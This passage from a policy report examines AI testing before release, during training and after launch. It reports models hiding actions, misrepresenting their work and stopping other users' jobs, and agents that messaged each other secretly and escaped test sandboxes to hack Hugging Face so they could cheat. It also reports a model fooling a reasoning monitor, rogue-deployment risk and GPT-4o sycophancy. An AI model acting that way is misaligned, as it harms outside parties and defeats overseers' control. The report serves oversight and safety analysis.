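Companies can fairly argue that internal use should face lighter rules than release. An employer knows who its users are, has contracts with them and can dismiss them. Most of the people a release test guards against, such as criminals who open accounts under false names, have no access. Stix and colleagues accept that limiting a model to selected teams could reduce the risk, but add that it could reduce accountability, since fewer people would know what the model can do or how their colleagues use it. A count of employees also leaves out the AI agents that use the model, which may greatly outnumber them. The number of users also has little effect on whether a thief can reach the weights.

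The company also controls the environment. It owns or rents the machines, and it can record every request, withdraw a permission or switch the model off, which it can't do after an open-weight release. But these controls protect people only if the company sets them up. The environment also holds the things most worth stealing or sabotaging, including the weights and the code for the next model, and it may not be sealed off from the outside world, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed.

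The strongest argument against barring all internal use until testing is complete is that people have to use a model to test it properly. Some faults appear only in long, messy, real tasks, and a company that barred internal use might never find them. Full testing of every checkpoint would also be slow. The AI Security Institute estimates that even a light round of tests takes one to two weeks, and a team may have a new checkpoint before the round is over.

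This argument supports a gradual start, with a few people using the model under close monitoring before the rest of the company gets it, but it does not support leaving internal use unchecked. METR asked for tests before *widespread* internal use, so a cautious company and its critics could agree on a small trial. They would still have to agree on how much testing should come before everyone else in the company gets access, and whether anyone outside it should see the results.

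### How long models stay inside, and what companies test first

Companies often use their models for weeks or months before launch. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months, and it finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024. OpenAI spent part of that time on safety research, so a long delay can be a sign of caution, but it also lengthens the period that a launch test doesn't cover.

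In a more recent case, Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February 2026 and published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues also put the period of internal use at six weeks or more. They recommend that a developer write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and that the report include an argument that the model is safe to use.

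Anthropic ran a 24-hour review before those six weeks began. It had previously let staff use a model as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready, but this model's signs of strong ability worried the company enough to add the review. Only a small group could use the model while a team ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. For example, they replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights. The team found no sign of coherent hidden goals and recommended going ahead, although it noticed that the model sometimes misrepresented its own work.

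The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic saw during internal use. In a few dozen significant incidents, the model took reckless steps to finish a task or, in rare cases, hid what it had done. When a researcher asked it to stop one test job, it also stopped similar jobs belonging to all other users. In another case, it put internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. Anthropic believes the model was trying to complete its tasks by unacceptable means, and found no sign that it was pursuing a separate goal.

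Anthropic gave several reasons for the failure. Its automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, and rare behaviour shows up only in a large number of sessions. Anthropic had kept the group small for safety, so the model was used for fewer kinds of task. A team with 24 hours also tends to look for the most blatant faults. Anthropic still thought the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it, with rehearsals on earlier checkpoints and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

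This history supports both sides of the argument about leniency. Internal use revealed faults that the tests had missed, and Anthropic adjusted the training in response. But staff and company systems were exposed to the risk in the meantime, and Anthropic admits that it did not know how large the risk was when it first let staff use the model. Nearly all the incidents, including all the most severe, involved earlier versions. The final version behaved better, so testing it alone would have missed what the earlier versions had done. The incidents appear in the system card because Anthropic had monitored internal use and chose to report them.

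Anthropic's review was internal, and there is less evidence on when outside testers examine models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) sent a survey to eight leading AI companies. In answers from November 2025, only three companies said whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal use. One said before and one said after. The third had finished outside tests for scheming, hacking and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested) before broad internal use, but not necessarily its other outside tests.

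The companies' risk management requirements for internal use also differed. One had no formal requirements, while another required the same effort as for external release. OpenAI referred to its Preparedness Framework, which requires extra safeguards during development for a model that reaches or is likely to reach the "Critical" level of ability, whether or not OpenAI releases it. OpenAI said it had no such model at the time. Two companies said they restricted access to helpful-only models, and one said it recorded all internal use and kept the records for at least 30 days.

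These answers are too few to estimate a rate for the industry, and companies with poor practices had good reason not to reply. But they do show that leading developers had no common rule in late 2025. An analyst therefore can't tell whether an outside test reported in a system card came before staff began using the model unless the card gives both dates.

### METR's assessment of four companies

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tried to measure the risk from internal use directly. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text in which they reason before answering). Each company also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the technology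 was improving.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", which it defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

METR assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to verify. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

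The evidence on motive came largely from real incidents, including some that companies had reported to METR privately. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme steps to gain long-term power. This evidence supports the early part of Apollo's first scenario, in which a model learns to get around obstacles, but not the later part, in which it seeks power for its own sake.

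On opportunity, METR tested internal monitoring and found that it caught many harmful actions but varied in quality.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, though it did not report that any had happened. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. This second conclusion is reassuring only if the company suspects something, because otherwise it would not investigate.

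A release test of one model could not have produced this finding, which depends partly on the company's monitoring and on how staff use all its models together. METR therefore designed the exercise to assess a whole company and to be repeated periodically, whatever the release schedule. The finding also applies only to the period assessed. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

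The terms of the exercise gave METR more independence than it had in earlier work. The companies had no right to approve the public report and received a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But until a company approved the release of its unpublished information, it could leave for any reason without public notice. A reader therefore cannot tell whether another company joined and then left, or whether the four that stayed had the least to hide.

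The companies could also redact or anonymise unpublished information about themselves. METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. METR also admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its choices. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. They are reasonable evidence about the four companies as a group, but a regulator could not use them to decide which was the most careful.

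Later reviews show how much such terms can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an agreement that let Anthropic veto or redact the whole review, though Anthropic did neither. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Outside reviewers with good access can therefore learn a great deal that the public cannot check.

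Those reviewers can also disagree with the company on something important. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Access for selected partners

Companies release some models to selected outside organisations but not to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a limited number of organisations that maintain important software, and restricted its use to cybersecurity. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic wanted defenders to have this ability before attackers did. It was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without offering it for general sale.

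The risks of this arrangement fall between those of internal use and those of release. Anthropic still holds the weights and chooses the users, so misuse by strangers is much less likely than after a public launch. But the model now works on other organisations' systems, and the partners decide what it can access there. Anthropic urged them not to use it where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse damage, which shows that it did not expect its own safeguards to be enough. Small trials with outside partners had produced no reports of serious incidents of this kind. That is mildly reassuring, but the faults found inside Anthropic were rare and appeared only after heavy use.

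For testing purposes, an analyst should treat the first outside access as a launch, as California law does. That date may come before the announcement. For example, Anthropic had shared earlier versions of Mythos Preview with some outside pilot users, and those versions behaved the worst. The developer's own staff also keep using the model after partners get it, often with different permissions, so checks on internal use have to continue.

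A related problem can arise in a wider release when a developer offers one model in two configurations. Anthropic (2026) later described Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one new model, an arrangement it adopted because of the model's powerful capabilities. An analyst then has to find out which configuration the evaluators tested, who can use the other one, and which one the company's own staff use.

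## Checking for risk during training and testing

A model can also cause harm before its developer's staff use it for real work. Developers let models run code and use software tools during training and when testing what they can do. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI did not realise that its models were responsible until more than a week after the break-in began.

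### What OpenAI knew, and when

The dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report. OpenAI never intended to release the internal research model behind most of the activity. In the table, "agents" are copies of a model that use tools to work on separate tasks.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
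| May | Left messages for one another during training, although they were supposed to be isolated, and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed in late May |
| 27 June | Set off a security alert during a hacking test | Responders traced the activity to the test and let it continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded a shared internal service until it failed | Took the service offline, repaired it and resumed hacking tests |
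| 8 July | Regained access to the internet | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 16–17 July | | Learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's public statement, and asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Set off another alert | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | Connected the break-in to its own models, and said so publicly the next day |

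OpenAI therefore had evidence of the problem about six weeks before the break-in. The responders on 27 June worked out that agents were passing messages to each other, but the leaders who handled the failure on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their significance. OpenAI has since admitted that some early signs should have led to a faster response.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. The harm was far less than the catastrophes that companies' safety frameworks are meant to prevent, but the agents broke into a company that had no part in the test, which is enough to refute the claim that little harm is possible before launch.

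OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products. It said in its first statement that it does this deliberately in such tests to measure the most a model can do (OpenAI, 2026). It also had monitors that read a model's reasoning and flag dangerous plans. These covered many training runs and most of the coding agents that staff used, but not these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, which is at least nine days before the alert that led it to act.

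### Which rule would have caught it

A release test would not have caught the problem, because the main model was never going to be released. A minority of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, but a release test of the finished product could have missed the danger in that model too. OpenAI later found that models could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, so a model that behaves well in the product can still behave badly in a test without those protections.

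A rule requiring a test before internal use might not have applied either. OpenAI has not published enough about how it used the research model to show whether staff relied on it for real work. If the rule had applied, it could easily have required a hacking test, and the agents escaped during a hacking test. A test of whether the model respected limits would have been more useful, if OpenAI had run it first and in a properly sealed environment.

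A check during training had the best chance of preventing the break-in. When OpenAI went back over one of the training runs that produced the model, it found that agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch and engaged in the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour, so delay probably made the problem worse. A scheduled review in June, with a rule to pause if such behaviour was rising, would have left weeks to act. But OpenAI found these trends after using hindsight to improve its monitors, and a reviewer in June might not have thought to look for agents leaving each other notes.

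Continuous monitoring would have given less warning, but it would not have depended on the date of a review. It would have worked only if someone had acted on the alarm, and on 27 June staff received an alarm and let the test continue. The rule most likely to have prevented the break-in is therefore a check during training, backed by continuous monitoring and a duty to stop when either one finds a serious problem. An analyst should ask a developer what finding obliges it to stop a run and, because the break-in began on a Saturday, who can give the order at a weekend.

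### What outside investigators could confirm

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help them and their "peers" cheat on the test.

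The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, and they read about 1,300 records of agents' work that included the agents' private reasoning. But they had only six days on site, they could not question the main model, and OpenAI could remove unpublished information from their account. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They found errors in those agents' work and could not rule out that the agents had misled them.

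OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which matters most for the question of timing. Nearly all the evidence came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the events in training in May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its plans for improvement. Wijk and colleagues therefore provide good independent evidence about what the agents did during the break-in, but OpenAI's accounts of the earlier warnings and of what its monitors would have caught come only from the company. The admission about the warnings is fairly credible because it embarrasses OpenAI. The claim about the monitors makes its new policy look good, so outsiders should test it before a regulator relies on it.

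### How OpenAI changed its rules

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to both the incident and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety, but the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The pause is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to an incident alone. OpenAI's largest planned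 training run was still on hold in late August. By October the company was resuming frontier training with stronger containment, as it explained in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

The new monitoring rules matter more here than the pause because they do not depend on a launch. OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires them whenever the model uses tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June would have had to justify letting the test continue.

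OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored work. The rule also relies on OpenAI itself to judge how capable a model will be before its training is complete, and a model that it underestimates could run without the monitors. A simpler rule would cover every model that can run code, but it would use more computing power.

OpenAI went further in September with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make such documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November, it was describing its safeguards for research, internal use and outside use separately in *Managing frontier AI risk*. One of the largest developers has therefore largely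 abandoned the discrete-release assumption in its own policy, though no law requires it to follow that policy.

### Other incidents in the summer of 2026

The news from OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during hacking tests, after a mistake left an outside partner's test environment connected to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed a similar incident on 4 August. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, although it found no resulting harm.

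METR (2026) wrote at the end of August that a first scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. But a first scan can miss incidents. Anthropic later found a fourth, which dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by the time of its first report had not noticed anything either. A developer that reviews its records only after a scandal may therefore learn of a break-in too late to limit the damage.

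### Was the problem timing or security?

These incidents can also be read as failures of secure testing that had little to do with when the tests took place. Anthropic at first described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It still believes that they would not have happened if the partner's environment had been isolated as planned. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, a choice it had judged acceptable for weaker models and did not revisit quickly enough. The design of the tests also contributed. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. If this reading is right, the remedy is better containment and fairer tasks.

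This is largely true, but it does not explain everything. OpenAI's first warnings came from ordinary training tasks, including one that involved filling in a spreadsheet, so better hacking tests would not have removed the behaviour. Anthropic also changed its mind, concluding in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In a simulation of the most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about what a simulation can show, but it also reported that its pre-release checks had not given it any warning of misbehaviour this serious, which means they failed at their intended purpose.

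Even if the rival reading were entirely right, a rule that begins at launch would still start too late, because a test environment has to be secure before the first dangerous test. That test may take place months before a release or in a project that never leads to one. The necessary measures depend on which reading is right, but either way they have to be in place before launch.

These break-ins also complicate the case for more early testing, because every one of them happened during a test meant to make models safer. Testing earlier means running less finished models, often with their safeguards off, and each extra round is another chance for something to go wrong. That chance depends heavily on the conditions. In AISI's test, agents with open internet access went out of bounds in about one run in twelve. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in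 23,500. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but the gap suggests that the number of tests is a poor measure of the danger.

Delaying the tests would not remove this exposure, since staff or customers would then be using a model whose abilities nobody had measured. It makes more sense to check the test environment first, and to switch off a model's safeguards only when live monitoring is running and someone is ready to stop the test. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for a test, and is introducing monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

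Detection also depends on the type of monitor. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but another set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model had asserted in its reasoning that the internet it could reach was only a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

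## Detecting unannounced changes to a released model

A developer can keep changing a model after launch without changing the product's name. The launch test results then describe an earlier version, and the third claim in the discrete-release assumption, that the model tested is the model later used, is no longer true. Users and regulators may have no way of knowing when this happens.

### What can change under the same name

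A model offered through an app or an API has several parts that the developer can change separately. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that most rules cover the weights, although many changes are to other parts.

| What changes | Example | Would the developer normally retest the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Further training on users' feedback | Yes, but often with fewer tests than at launch |
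| System prompt | A new instruction to keep answers short | Partly, mostly for quality |
| Filters | A looser rule for blocking requests | Probably the filter alone |
| Routing | Sending some requests to a cheaper model | Unclear |
| Numerical precision | Storing each weight with fewer digits to save money | Probably for quality |
| Serving software | A new way of spreading requests over machines | Probably as ordinary software |

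Much of the last column is inference, because companies publish little about how they check small changes. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers documented substantial retesting, and those six did so only for major releases. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it ran safety tests on every update to a ChatGPT model, but that it did red teaming and tests for severe risks, such as help with bioweapons, only for potentially frontier models and risky new products. A routine update could therefore reach the public without the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk. A company might loosen a filter with even less testing, although the model's original safety case may have depended on that filter.

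### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. One of them, rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and told them what they wanted to hear. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI recognised as a possible danger to mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

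OpenAI published two accounts of the GPT‑4o update that made the model more sycophantic. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that OpenAI had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The longer second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check.

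The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and nobody had asked the experts to look for it. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

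By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update prominently because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes were not detailed enough.

OpenAI tested the update but not for sycophancy, so a rule that every update must be retested would not have prevented the problem. Better notice would have helped outsiders connect the strange answers to a new version, but they would still have needed a test for sycophancy to measure the change. OpenAI has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

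### Changed instructions and faulty software

A developer can change a model's behaviour drastically without any new training. On the night of 7 July 2025, a software update at xAI added a set of old instructions to Grok, the company's chatbot on the social network X. The instructions stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). During that time, Grok reinforced hate speech that was already in a thread. A statement from the Grok account, reproduced by Willison (2025), attributed this to a few lines that told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering.

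Grok had a similar problem in May, when somebody made an unauthorised change to its prompt. xAI responded by publishing its prompts, as VentureBeat reported. This was useful but didn't prevent the July incident, in which the old instructions came in through a separate piece of code. A published prompt helps outsiders only if it matches what the live system receives.

A released model's behavior can change without anyone deciding to change it. In August and early September 2025, three software faults made Claude's answers worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that requests went to the wrong servers, answers contained odd characters or broken code, and a system picked poorer responses too often. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the faults went undetected for weeks and, at the worst point,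 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A duty to announce planned changes would not have covered these faults, because Anthropic didn't know about them.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a similar problem in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a new instruction to keep answers short. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. The API was unaffected, so an outsider who monitored only the API would not have detected the problem.

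These failures reduced quality, and Anthropic reported no dangerous behaviour as a result. But a fault that makes a model forget why it started a task could also affect how it handles a safety instruction.

### Comparing answers from two dates

An outsider who can't inspect a model can check it for changes by sending it the same prompts on different dates and comparing the answers. One answer from each date proves little, because a model's answers vary partly at random. The tester therefore keeps the settings fixed, collects many answers on each date, and runs a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether two sets of observations could plausibly have come from the same source.

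In an early study of this kind in 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. They also measured how often a version changed its answer when asked the same question again, which a tester needs to know to tell a real change from ordinary variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives these rates as 2.8% and 7.0%.

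Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that the study confused behaviour with ability. For example, the later version of GPT-4 often put formatting marks around its code, so the code failed an automatic check even when the program was sound. The objection is right about ability, which matters when a regulator wants to know whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Safeguards, however, depend on behaviour. A model that starts answering dangerous requests it used to refuse has become riskier to offer, even if its abilities have not changed.

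*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared the behaviour of a fixed version of a model in June and August. The model could still reason at length, but how often it did so had changed. One measure of its moral judgements had halved, while a closely related one was unchanged. A single overall score could have hidden the change completely.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a general test that needs nothing except the model's answers. They start with a simple measure of similarity, k, which lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they match. If p and p′ are answers from the reference model, and q and q′ are answers from the API under test, the statistic is:

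**MMD = average k(p, p′) + average k(q, q′) − 2 × average k(p, q)**

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how often answers match across two sets with how often they match within each set. If both sets come from the same model, these rates are about equal and the result is close to zero. If the models differ, answers match less often across the sets and the result rises. To check whether a value is too large to be chance, the tester can pool all the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two new sets, and recalculate MMD for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, the test reports a change at the 5% significance level.

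In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. The changes included storing the weights at lower precision and adding hidden watermarks to the text, although the test was much weaker at detecting the mildest loss of precision. It could also detect a small amount of further training, even on data unrelated to the test prompts.

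Gao and colleagues then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and some differed more than they would have if the company had substituted another model. Each check cost less than a dollar. Liang, a member of the team, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The team disclosed this and did not share the results with any provider before publication.

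Llama suited this test because anyone can download the original weights and use them as the reference. With a closed model, an outsider can only compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones. That can reveal a change since the first sample, but it can't confirm that the first sample came from the version the evaluators tested. Evaluators could check this with little extra work by saving a few hundred answers to fixed prompts during the pre-release test and repeating the prompts on launch day.

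### Cheaper alarms

Model Equality Testing costs little per run, but running it every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that costs less because it compares probabilities instead of whole answers. Before a model produces each token (a word or part of a word), it gives every possible token a probability, and some APIs report the highest ones. The method sends the single letter "x" many times and asks for one token in reply each time. To compare two periods, it averages the logarithm of each token's probability within each period, then takes the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. Random reshuffling again shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

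In controlled tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. The team monitored 189 services, most of them for several months, and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, whose users might reasonably expect stability. None of the companies the team contacted confirmed a change, though one, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly.

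The team found no changes in 19 OpenAI services, which is some evidence that OpenAI's dated versions were stable during that period. Facchini (2026) found a change over a longer period. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini asked a dated version of GPT-4.1 to make investment decisions about fictional start-ups in September 2025, then repeated the exercise a year later with identical prompts. The model still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Facchini had not recorded which version the API reported in 2025, and offers a change in how OpenAI served the model as a possible but unproven explanation.

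Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and Le Merrer's team could reach reported probabilities. The 2026 method from Chauvin and colleagues works without them. It searches for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words. With the randomness setting at its minimum, even a tiny change in the model can make it strongly favour one of them. The tester needs only five such prompts, with three answers to each. Over 23 days, this method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. One change coincided with a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model. Most of the services were cheap, so the result doesn't show how often the leading developers' best models change.

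Neither method shows what has changed or whether the change is dangerous, and new hardware could trigger a detection as easily as new weights. A developer could also recognise the monitoring prompts and keep the model's answers to them constant, although it would risk embarrassment if anyone found out. Evaluators can best use these methods to decide when to run a proper safety test.

### How many answers a safety test needs

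Suppose a model gave harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests at launch, and an evaluator wants to be able to detect a rise to 4%. A standard formula gives the approximate number of answers needed from each version:

**n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Here p₁ is 0.02, p₂ is 0.04, z₁ is 1.96 (for a two-sided test at 5% significance) and z₂ is 0.84 (for 80% power). The first term comes to about 7.85, the expression in square brackets to 0.058, and the squared difference to 0.0004. The evaluator therefore needs about 1,140 answers per version, or 2,280 in total.

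Increases in rarer harms take far more answers to detect. A doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 answers per version, and at 80% power the test would still miss one in five real rises of that size. An evaluator who ran the test every week at 5% significance would also expect two or three false alarms a year, even if the model never changed. A first alarm should therefore lead to a repeat test before anyone accuses the developer.

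The formula also assumes that the answers are independent. A thousand answers to only ten prompts provide little information about dangerous requests in general, so the evaluator needs a wide range of prompts. The evaluator also needs answers from the old version, which can only be collected before the developer withdraws it.

### Version numbers, change logs and notice

Developers could save outsiders much of the work of detecting changes. The easiest step is to give every configuration, including its prompt and filters, a version number and to report that number with each answer. All nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's comparison offered some kind of versioned name, but only two published a central list showing which dated version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek used one name, "deepseek-chat", for ten successive releases over nineteen months. None of the seven developers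 with a chatbot revealed which dated version the chatbot was running.

Outsiders also have to trust that a developer's version number is accurate. No developer in the comparison gave them a way to verify that the model in service was the one in its safety report. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, came closest by labelling each version with a digital fingerprint that changes if the files change. The technology therefore exists, but users still have to trust the host to report the fingerprint honestly.

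Keeping a change log takes staff time, and someone has to decide what belongs in it. Eight of the nine developers kept one, but they recorded new models and prices more reliably than changes in behaviour, and only two developers clearly marked changes that affected safety. Current law largely leaves developers to judge whether a change is "material". Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing this vague test with three triggers. Developers would have to log any change to a prompt, filter or other component, update their documentation when answers drift measurably, and run a full new evaluation when abilities or refusals shift markedly. Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and accept that developers might learn to keep their scores steady on the test questions while behaviour drifted elsewhere.

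Fixed versions let customers decide when to switch to a new one. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies building on a model run their own safety and performance checks on each update and block any that fail. This works only while the old version remains available. Keeping it available ties up expensive hardware and leaves users exposed to any weakness the new version corrects.

Notice periods give customers and evaluators time to retest, but existing ones are short and unreliable. Facchini found that developers promised between zero and six months' notice, in documents they could edit at any time. In both cases that could be checked, the developers did not give the promised notice. A longer period would delay improvements as well as harmful changes.

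The best argument against advance notice is security. If a developer finds a way to make its model give instructions for a weapon, announcing the repair two weeks ahead would give attackers two weeks to exploit the flaw. A detailed change log entry could also help them find the same weakness in other companies' models. Speed can matter for ordinary faults too, as when OpenAI changed GPT-4o's prompt on a Sunday night without waiting for the full rollback.

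This argument justifies making the repair immediately and withholding the details for a while, but not keeping the old version number, because attackers could find out for a few cents that something had changed. A workable exception would let the developer act at once if it changed the version number, told the regulator confidentially what it had done, and published an explanation by a fixed deadline. The developer should also retest the model soon after the repair, since a hurried change to a filter or prompt can have side effects.

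Outsiders would still need permission to test whether the change logs are accurate. Six of the nine developers had terms of service that banned benchmarking or restricted competing uses broadly enough to discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest, which would allow these checks and place little burden on developers.

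## Testing a model whose training does not stop

Version numbers and change logs help most when a developer updates a model every few weeks or months. Some developers now update theirs several times a day, and a model's behaviour can also change during use without a new version. People often call both "continual learning". *RADE* (2026), a proposal for controlling deployed language models, argues that the demands grouped under this term arise on different timescales and that developers should change the weights to meet only some of them. For testing, the term covers three separate processes.

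One way to keep training a model after release is to retrain it frequently. The developer collects users' reactions to the current checkpoint, trains on them and puts a new checkpoint into service. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has done this commercially since 2025. Each checkpoint is a fixed model that evaluators could test if they had time.

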